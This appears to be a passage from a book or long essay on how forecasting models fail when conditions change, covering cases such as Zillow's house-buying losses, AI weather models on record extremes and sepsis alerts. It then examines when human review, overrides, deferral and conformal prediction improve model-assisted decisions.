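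Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These are much better than the old model's, but results still varied a lot between institutions, and staff received many alerts for patients who didn't have sepsis. A model with high discrimination can still produce many false alarms when a condition is rare, as the garrison found when attacks came on 1% of days. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

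### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, had long published automated estimates of house prices. In 2018 it began buying houses, making minor repairs and reselling them. To make a profit, it had to predict what each house would sell for several months later.

US house prices rose at a record pace in early 2021, and then growth slowed. Zillow bought nearly 9,700 houses in the third quarter and sold about 3,000. Its filing for that quarter recorded a $304m write-down on houses that it had bought for more than it expected to sell them for. In November it announced that it would close its house-buying programme, and its annual accounts show that the business lost $881m before tax in 2021.

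Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. The forecasts were wrong, and this was probably a concept shift, because houses with the same features and recent price no longer gained value as quickly as before. But the size of the loss also depended on how Zillow used its forecasts. It was expanding fast, and could have bought fewer houses or offered less for them while it was unsure.

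When a company buys houses based on its forecasts, errors also cost more than a backtest would show. Suppose half of its valuations are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. A backtest on all the houses would find no bias, because the errors average out. But owners who know what their houses are worth will accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the company will overpay by $20,000 on every house it buys.

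Zillow's rivals, Opendoor and Offerpad, used similar methods in the same market and stayed in business, which suggests the market shift alone didn't cause Zillow's home-buying business to fail. But Opendoor lost about $1.4bn in 2022, after mortgage rates rose, so it may only have been luckier than Zillow in 2021. We don't know what human valuers would have offered for the same houses.

### Forecasts of Covid-19 deaths

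In March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, began publishing widely used forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in each US state. Its first model had few past epidemics to learn from, so it relied heavily on the curve of deaths in Wuhan, where a very strict lockdown had brought deaths down quickly. American lockdowns were looser, which meant that deaths could follow a different course after the same early rise.

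Roman Marchant and colleagues compared the model's next-day forecasts with the deaths that states then reported. The reported number should have fallen outside the model's 95% range 5% of the time, but it did so as much as 70% of the time. The institute revised its model repeatedly.

Unusually, researchers also scored human experts' forecasts in the same crisis. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, to forecast quantities such as the number of UK deaths by the end of the year. The experts gave ranges that they were 75% sure contained the answer, but only 44% of the ranges did. For members of the public, the figure was 12%. The experts and the American model were forecasting different things, so we can't tell which forecasts were better, but both were far too confident.

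### AI weather models and broken records

Each of these cases concerns one model and one change, and it's hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Weather provides better evidence because forecasters can check millions of predictions within days. Researchers can also compare forecasts for the same places and dates from models that learn from past weather and models that use physical laws.

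A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. Many people consider HRES, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the best of these models. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on decades of reconstructed global weather to predict how one day's weather turns into the next. It can produce a forecast in minutes on a single chip instead of a supercomputer.

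*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. It counts a record whenever the weather at a place on land went beyond its most extreme value for that calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the training data. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring places hit by the same heatwave or storm.

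Across all weather, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every range from half a day to ten days. The AI models forecast these events as too mild, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme weather in the training data. The AI models also tended to miss the same records, so averaging their forecasts would not have helped much.

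Their explanation is that physical laws continue to apply beyond past weather. Sunlight warms dry ground according to the same equations whether the old record was 38°C or 42°C. A neural network's training constrains its forecasts only where there are examples. Two networks could agree on every day up to 38°C and disagree completely above it, and the training data would not show which was right. The equations supply causal knowledge of the kind that robust agents need, and physicists obtained much of it from experiments rather than from weather records. (Physics-based models also contain approximations for things like clouds, which people have tuned to past weather, so they can fail in new conditions too.)

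Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this more directly in 2025. They trained one version of the AI weather model FourCastNet on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another without any tropical cyclones of category 3 or above. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, but the second didn't extrapolate from the many weaker storms in its training data and could not accurately forecast category 5 cyclones. They also trained versions with strong cyclones removed from only one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic. Those versions still had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from storms in other oceans.

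### How to score a forecast of a record

Other researchers have disputed whether Zhang and colleagues' comparison was fair to the AI models. Suppose the temperature tomorrow is equally likely to be 36°C or 40°C, and the record is 39°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the mean, 38°C. Scored only on days when the record is broken, it is always 2 degrees too low, even though its forecast was the best possible. A model that always forecasts 40°C scores perfectly on those days, but its average squared error over all days is 8, compared with 4 for the first model. Scoring only more extreme days makes even a perfect forecast of the mean look worse, so errors that grow with the size of the record don't prove that a model can't extrapolate.

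Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran other tests, including some that counted false alarms, which also favoured HRES. But Zhang later co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared HRES with three AI models on the weather of 2022 and found that the winner depended on the score. HRES generally did best when only the records that happened were scored, but an AI model called Aurora generally did best on a score that also penalised false alarms.

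| Model | Heat records missed | Heat forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

Which model is more useful depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as with the bank's action threshold. For every 1,000 heat records, HRES catches about 263 more than Aurora and raises about 878 more false alarms. HRES's warnings are therefore better for a city if missing a record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The score on which HRES did badly weights the errors in roughly the opposite way, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss.

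Biegert and colleagues also found that the models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about which records would fall, except for Pangu-Weather's, which contained less. The models differed mainly in how readily they forecast a record. That difference is easier to fix than a lack of information, because an office that wants more warnings can issue one when an AI model's forecast is slightly below the record.

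### Newer AI models that give probabilities

Most weather services now run an ensemble, meaning they run a model dozens of times with small variations. If 10 of 50 runs break the record, the estimated chance of a record is about 20%. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, so researchers can use the Brier score to compare them fairly with physics-based models.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record heat in 2022. In forecasting records three days ahead, two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, had Brier scores 24% and 21% better than the European centre's physics-based ensemble. When a record fell, the temperature was above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble 39–45% of the time, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, and above every forecast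 in an AI ensemble 9–21% of the time.

A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, based on its errors in 2018 and 2019, closed some of this gap. The corrected ensemble missed records completely only 9–16% of the time, about as rarely as the AI ensembles, but it now forecast records too often, and its Brier score improved by only 14%. Learning from past errors and calculating from physical laws can therefore work well together.

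Thermometers don't cover the globe, so researchers also have to decide what the weather was, using reconstructions that fill in the gaps. One reconstruction contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and another 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles clearly did better on the second, which their developers had used to fine-tune them, but the results on the first were mixed. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again did better, by 7–10% for records three days ahead, a much smaller lead than on the second reconstruction.

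In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on weather well past the old records. Their main score assesses forecasts of both the chance and the size of a record, and counts false alarms. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55–62% better at a much higher threshold. This seems to contradict the idea that AI forecasts are capped.

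But most of the improvement at the higher threshold came from days when the extreme heat didn't happen. The physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 occasions when it occurred, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones, even though its overall score was 61% better. Twenty-eight cases, some probably from the same heatwave, are too few to establish which model is better when such heat occurs. The physics-based ensemble's false alarms may also partly reflect a mismatch with the reconstruction that defined the records. For cold, the AI ensembles did better even on the extremes that happened. For wind, the results were mixed, and one small AI model was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble even at the old record.

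AI models also have mixed results on tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI ensemble predicted storm positions better than the physics-based one for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it underestimated their strongest winds at short and medium range, where the physics-based ensemble came closer. An evacuation planner should probably use the AI forecast to judge where a storm will land, but should be careful about using it to decide how strong a shelter must be. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, which beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall, did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

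These findings may be reconciled by the fact that a local record need not be new to a model trained on the whole world. A temperature that London has never had can be ordinary in Madrid. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, perhaps because similar rain had fallen elsewhere. Sun's model could use storms from one ocean to forecast storms in another, but it failed when every strong cyclone on Earth was removed from its training data, which left it with nothing comparable. Similarly, a model might cope with a country's first debt crisis if it had learned from crises in other countries, but not with a kind of war that no country has fought. The analogy is loose, because the same physical laws apply in London and Madrid, while governments may respond to a crisis quite differently.

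### Language models with old training data

LLMs also become out of date after their training cutoff. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) measured this effect with Daily Oracle, a set of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions automatically generated from each day's news. The paper tested LLMs on questions about news from January 2020 to December 2024.

Over the period, average accuracy fell relative to its starting level by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and by 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. On true-or-false questions, it dropped from about 65% to 51%, barely better than tossing a coin.

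This is a backtest, so part of the fall in accuracy may be only because the models remembered answers from before their cutoff. But accuracy kept falling after the cutoff, which is better evidence that old training data make forecasts worse, though the questions may also have become harder.

Giving the models recent news articles improved their accuracy but didn't stop the decline, so missing facts were probably not the whole problem. A model can read the news correctly and still predict its effects wrongly, as in the tariff example. Alternatively, the search may have missed the articles that mattered.

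The models in this test are old now, and their successors have newer training data and better search tools. The near-parity between bots and professionals in the 2026 tournaments suggests that developers can overcome much of the problem. But those developers keep replacing the underlying models, so the tournaments don't show how well a model would forecast after four years without an update. If a company builds a 2026 model into its planning software and never replaces it, the forecasts could get worse as the model ages.

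### Failures that never make the news

Well-known failures aren't enough to estimate how often models fail. If fifty failures make the news in a year, they could be 10% of 500 models or 1% of 5,000. Reporters have little reason to write about a fraud model that worked as usual during a recession. On the other hand, many failures probably go unnoticed. People discovered Google's errors because the CDC published the correct figure every week, and Epic's because researchers at some hospitals checked. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients first.

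Weather forecasting largely avoids this problem, because researchers score every forecast, including the unremarkable ones. But the weather studies compare one kind of model with another. As Wessel and colleagues note, meteorologists adjust the models' output before the public sees it, and nobody in these studies scored the adjusted forecasts.

Most of the other cases also lack human forecasts to compare with the model's. When Zillow overpaid for houses, so did many private buyers, but few of them had written down a forecast that anyone could check. Recchia's survey of Covid-19 experts is an exception. Counting only the model's errors can make the person it replaced look better than they were. A hospital or company can avoid this by asking staff to record their forecasts before they see the model's, and scoring both.

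## Human review: when it improves a model's decisions

An organisation that has scored its staff's forecasts alongside its model's still has to decide who makes the final decision. Usually the model recommends a decision, and a person reviews the recommendation and can override it. Whether this improves decisions depends on which cases the reviewer overrides, and someone can be good at a job without being good at choosing those cases.

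### The override calculation

In a yes-or-no decision, an override replaces the model's answer with the opposite one, so it is right exactly when the model was wrong. Let o be the share of all cases that a reviewer overrides, and q the share of those overrides that are right. The reviewer corrects an error in a share oq of cases and introduces one in a share o(1 − q). If all errors are equally costly, accuracy changes by

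o(2q − 1)

Overriding therefore helps only if more than half of the overrides are right.

| Model's error rate | Reviewer overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% of cases, at random | 20% | −6 points |
| 20% | 10% of cases, chosen with some skill | 60% | +2 points |
| 50%, after a shift | 10% of cases, at random | 50% | None |

Random overrides are right as often as the model is wrong, so they reduce accuracy most when the model is most accurate. Once conditions have changed so much that the model is no better than a coin toss, random overrides don't reduce accuracy.

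A reviewer can improve on a model without being more accurate than it is. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. If the reviewer overrides the model every time they disagree, the final decisions are only as accurate as the reviewer's own. To improve on a more accurate model, the reviewer has to override it in some disagreements and defer to it in the others.

Consider a reviewer who notices 80% of a model's errors but also objects to 5% of its correct answers. If the model is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 16 errors and introduces 49, which lowers accuracy by 3.3 points. If conditions change and the model is wrong in 200 cases, the same reviewer fixes 160 errors and introduces 40, which raises accuracy by 12 points. An organisation that tests its reviewers only in normal conditions may decide that they are useless and dismiss them shortly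 before it needs them. (This assumes that the reviewer copes with the new conditions, which nobody can take for granted.)

Some errors usually do more harm than others. As before, let B be the gain from acting when some condition is true, and C the loss from acting when it is false. If q is the probability that a change is correct, changing a decision from holding back to acting gains qB − (1 − q)C on average. This is worthwhile when q is above C/(B + C), the usual threshold for acting. Changing a decision from acting to holding back is worthwhile when q is above B/(B + C).

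For the $1,000 card payment in the earlier example, B is $1,020 and C is $40. Letting staff stop payments that the model approved benefits the bank if more than about 4% of the stopped payments are fraudulent. Letting them release payments that the model refused benefits the bank only if more than about 96% of the released payments are honest. If 60% of a reviewer's stops and 60% of their releases were correct, the bank would gain an average of $596 per payment stopped and lose an average of $384 per payment released. The bank might sensibly let this reviewer stop payments but not release them.

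### Do people and models do better together?

Experiments usually find that people do better with a model than without one, but not as well as the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these set-ups, so they were mostly tests of human review.

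The results depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
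| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers are worst at judging when to override the model where it is most accurate, which is where an organisation would most want to use it.

The better of the two is a demanding standard because an organisation can't know in advance which that will be, as in the venture tournament. Combinations fell 0.27 short of that standard on decisions between fixed options, but beat it by 0.19 when people had to create something, such as a text or an image. The estimate for creative tasks is too imprecise to rule out no gain. Proposing options is more like creating something than choosing, so people and models may work together better on that part of strategy.

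Most of these experiments predate the spread of LLMs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that included the AI's own score, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the inputs are probably wrong. But the two analyses found effects in the same direction despite sharing almost no studies.

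### Radiologists who had the AI's estimate

A model's advice can fail to help even when experts take it seriously. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether each radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use. They scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

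The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to them, but on average their accuracy did not improve. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, in contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. (The specialists who set the standard had read the history too, which may have made it look more useful.)

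Agarwal and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray. If 10% of patients have a condition and a shadow on the image multiplies the odds by four, a patient with the shadow has about a 31% chance of having the condition. A radiologist who notices the shadow and then counts the AI's detection of it as separate evidence will multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 64%.

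A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' estimates with the AI's would have outperformed both. The radiologists therefore knew something useful but had difficulty combining it with the AI's advice. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless people learn to do this better, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer.

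### The judges who beat the algorithm

The New York bail study compared judges with a model that none of them used. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it for any reason. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained about 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released more than half of those it would have detained.

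A judge may override the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers, and such overrides don't show how skilled she is. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those defendants had stayed in jail. To estimate their outcomes, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges, as in the New York study, though here they also had to extrapolate.

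On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the rest and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants with similar risk scores. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also differed from the rest in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed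 a serious violent offence while on release.

This is good evidence that some experts can improve on a model, but it would be hard to identify them from their CVs. A court would have to score each judge's overrides. If a judge's overrides are right 60% of the time, the court needs about 190 with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of showing that she does better than chance. A chief executive who overrides a forecast twice a year would take about 95 years to make that many.

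The judges' advantage may also be temporary. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so at least some of the information the best judges used was in that report. A newer model that could read the whole report might use it too.

### Doctors and language models

Recent medical trials have tested LLMs as advisers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered, saw an LLM's answer with its sources, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

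The paper's counts imply that the LLM alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, which is better than the physicians did with its help. If we treat the physicians as reviewers of the LLM, they replaced a wrong answer with the right one 31 times and a right answer with a wrong one 67 times. So q was about 0.32, and their review lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The comparison somewhat favours the LLM, because the questions came from published test sets that it may have seen in training. The physicians also had no patient to examine, so they could not notice anything that the question left out.

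Better design can make AI more useful to clinicians. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to an ordinary chatbot didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the chatbot did very well alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a version that analysed each case separately from the clinician, then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and criticised both. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their opinion before seeing the AI's, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted score.

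So the redesigned system brought clinicians close to the AI's level but not above it. The AI's agreement with a clinician was also weaker confirmation than it seemed, because seeing the clinician's diagnoses influenced its own. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had gone first.

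### Adjusting a forecast instead of overriding it

When the output is a probability, a reviewer doesn't have to accept or reject it. They can move it a little. If g is the better forecast and f the weaker one, the combined forecast is

g + λ(f − g)

where λ is how far to move towards the weaker forecast. If y is the outcome, coded 0 or 1, the best λ for the Brier score is the average of (f − g)(y − g) divided by the average of (f − g)². It is above zero whenever the weaker forecaster's disagreements tend to point towards the outcome, even if that forecaster is much less accurate overall.

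For example, a model might give each of 1,000 events a 70% chance. An analyst says 80% for half of them, of which 75% happen, and 40% for the other half, of which 65% happen. The analyst is much less accurate than the model. But moving the model's forecasts a fifth of the way towards the analyst's changes them to 72% and 64%, which removes four-fifths of the model's avoidable error. Averaging the two forecasts would double the model's original avoidable error.

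Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, reversed the roles by using LLMs to adjust forecasts from prediction markets, crowds and statistical models. On 4,974 questions, the best of four LLMs alone had a Brier score about 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Combining all four with those forecasts, using weights based on past results, improved the existing score by 3.35%. The LLMs got more weight when few people had taken part in the market or crowd.

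The gain is small and uncertain. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar, but the margin of error included zero. The LLMs also answered after the events, so they may have known some outcomes, though the researchers used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's training cutoff.

When the LLMs saw the existing forecast before making their own, the value they added fell by about half. An organisation that wants independent information from its staff should therefore collect their estimates before showing them the model's, then combine the two with a formula. Everett's clinicians did no worse when they saw the AI's answer first, but they combined the answers themselves and could have improved their scores just by moving towards the stronger AI's answer.

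### Over-reliance, shared errors and loss of skill

Reviewers often accept wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an LLM's output. Half of the physicians received advice with errors planted in three cases, and they scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice. Every physician had some AI advice, so the trial didn't test whether flawed advice is worse than none. The flawed advice was also wrong in half the cases, and few real systems are wrong that often.

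Citations can make the problem worse. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, some physicians had the right answer when the LLM had the wrong one. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the LLM's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when a source did. The numbers are small. The physicians also judged for themselves whether the sources were supportive, so the wrong answers in the second group may simply have been more plausible.

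A reviewer can also agree with a wrong model without having deferred to it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read the same cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. In only 12 of those 93 did a correct diagnosis become incorrect. In the other 81, the pathologists had also been wrong without the AI, so training them to resist it would have done little, and those cases needed a reviewer who made different mistakes.

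Over time, reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their review useful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study. In that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

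The effect on trainees may be different. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though they studied only six. Using AI could plausibly help beginners learn what to look for while making experts less attentive, but neither study is strong enough to establish this.

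A modest loss of skill among reviewers can make human review harmful instead of useful. If reviewers override 10% of the model's decisions and the share of those overrides that are correct falls from 60% to 45%, a gain in accuracy of 2 percentage points becomes a loss of 1. An organisation could guard against this by regularly having reviewers decide some cases without the model, which would also show whether they can still do the job if it fails.

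### Can required oversight do harm?

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a human to check it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require, for reasons like those described above. He also argued that the false assurance of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and for agencies and suppliers to blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

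Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the decision is suitable for one and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. He doesn't propose letting algorithms run without reviewers.

Even poor human review of a model may be better than none. People with a model usually do better than people alone, so a city that starts showing its judges risk scores may well improve their decisions, even if those decisions are less accurate than the algorithm's would be. Some reviewers, like the best 10% of bail judges, also add something that the algorithm can't.

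Who is right in this disagreement depends on whether the agency would adopt the algorithm if the law didn't offer human oversight as a safeguard. If it would, even weak review can catch a few bad errors. But if a legislature accepts the algorithm only because review is promised, the harm Green describes is real, and it includes every error the reviewer misses. His demand for evidence makes sense in both cases, because nobody can tell from a job description whether a reviewer's overrides will be right more than half the time.

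### Letting the model hand over cases

A system can send people only the cases where they are likely to help. The simplest way to do this is abstention, in which the model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a reviewer. Suppose false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the reviewer is wrong in 15% of cases, and the reviewer's time counts as much as another 5 percentage points of error. The model should then pass on any case where its own chance of being wrong is above 20%, meaning its predicted probability is between 20% and 80%.

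Abstention works badly if the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the reviewer. Learning to defer addresses this by using past cases that both the model and the expert answered to predict which will do better on each new case. For example, a model might be right in 95% of 700 routine cases and 45% of 300 unusual ones, while an expert is right in 75% of both. Overall, the model is right in 80% of cases and the expert in 75%, but sending only the unusual cases to the expert raises accuracy to 89%.

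Evidence for this is limited. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22 over the better of the two alone, with a wide margin of error. In the 2026 update, dividing up the work was associated with better results, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test. A deferral rule is also a predictor trained on past data, so it can send cases to the wrong place once the model, the expert or the conditions have changed.

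### Testing whether experts know something extra

Before paying for review, an organisation can check whether its experts have information that the model lacks. Rohan Alur and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). Their test pairs past cases that have the same model inputs and checks whether the expert could tell them apart. For example, there might be 100 pairs of patients with matching records, where the doctor admitted one patient in each pair and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need treatment. A doctor with no extra information would have admitted the right patient in about 50 pairs, and would get 65 or more right by luck only about 0.2% of the time.

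Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with internal bleeding, comparing their decisions with a standard risk score. Like the radiologists, the doctors had information that the algorithm missed, even though it was arguably more accurate than they were. In a later paper on X-rays, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), the researchers found that human judgement could improve on the algorithm for nearly 30% of patients, and that these patients could be identified in advance.

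The test needs many matching cases and a record of what happened in each, so it suits hospitals and banks. A government that has considered only three blockades can't use the test because it has no matching pairs to compare.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

If a model's confidence is unreliable, it is a poor guide to when the model should hand a decision to a person. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. The method takes, for example, 99 past cases that the model didn't train on. It scores the true answer in each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave it, so less expected answers score higher. The 90th lowest score becomes the cut-off. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

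If the cut-off is 0.7, the set includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 30%. For a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, the set contains only "honest", so the bank can approve it automatically. For a payment with a 40% chance, the set contains both "honest" and "fraudulent", so a person reviews it.

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model produces larger sets. The guarantee relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case and the 99 old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

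Exchangeability fails when conditions change, so the guarantee may be lost when it matters most. If thieves learn to imitate ordinary shopping, the system will keep giving the single answer "honest" for their payments. Some versions of the method widen the sets after each error, which restores the promised rate in the long run. These versions need prompt feedback on outcomes, so they would help a retailer forecasting daily sales far more than a garrison waiting for a rare attack.

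Even if the data hasn't shifted, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a system could leave out the true answer for every fraudulent payment and still include it 99% of the time. A bank can prevent this by calibrating separately on fraudulent payments, if it has enough of them.

### Recognising unfamiliar cases

Ideally, a model would flag cases unlike its training data for human review. Developers build detectors for this, but the detectors check only the inputs, so they can miss a concept shift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. They would not have flagged the insurer's even-numbered houses either.

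Detectors can also fail on inputs that are obviously strange to a person. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how likely an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than the photographs they were trained on. Other detectors do better on such tests, but they still need some assumption about what unfamiliar cases will look like, and an opponent can look for cases that violate it.

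Strategic decisions also pose the opposite problem, because almost all of them are unfamiliar in some way. A detector that flagged every merger as unprecedented would be correct but useless. A new feature matters only if it changes the outcome, and judging that requires some idea of what causes the outcome.

People have an advantage when they can see facts that never reach the model, as in the broken-leg case. An organisation could therefore ask reviewers to name such a fact before they override the model. The bail study gives some reason to think this would help, since the best judges relied on relevant information that the algorithm didn't use. But the weaker judges used outside facts too, so the organisation would still need to track whether the overrides turn out to be right, as Meehl suggested.

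### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Human review would have a role even if the model were more accurate than any person, because someone has to choose the aims, which in the simplest decisions means setting B and C. This is a reason for people to set the thresholds and constraints before the model is used and to revisit them when circumstances change, but not to second-guess each forecast.

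Accountability is another reason for human review, since voters can remove a minister and shareholders can replace a board, but neither can punish software. Yet making someone answerable doesn't necessarily make them a better reviewer. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards.

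Recommendations can also shift responsibility. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For instance, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can cite that advice if the person reoffends.

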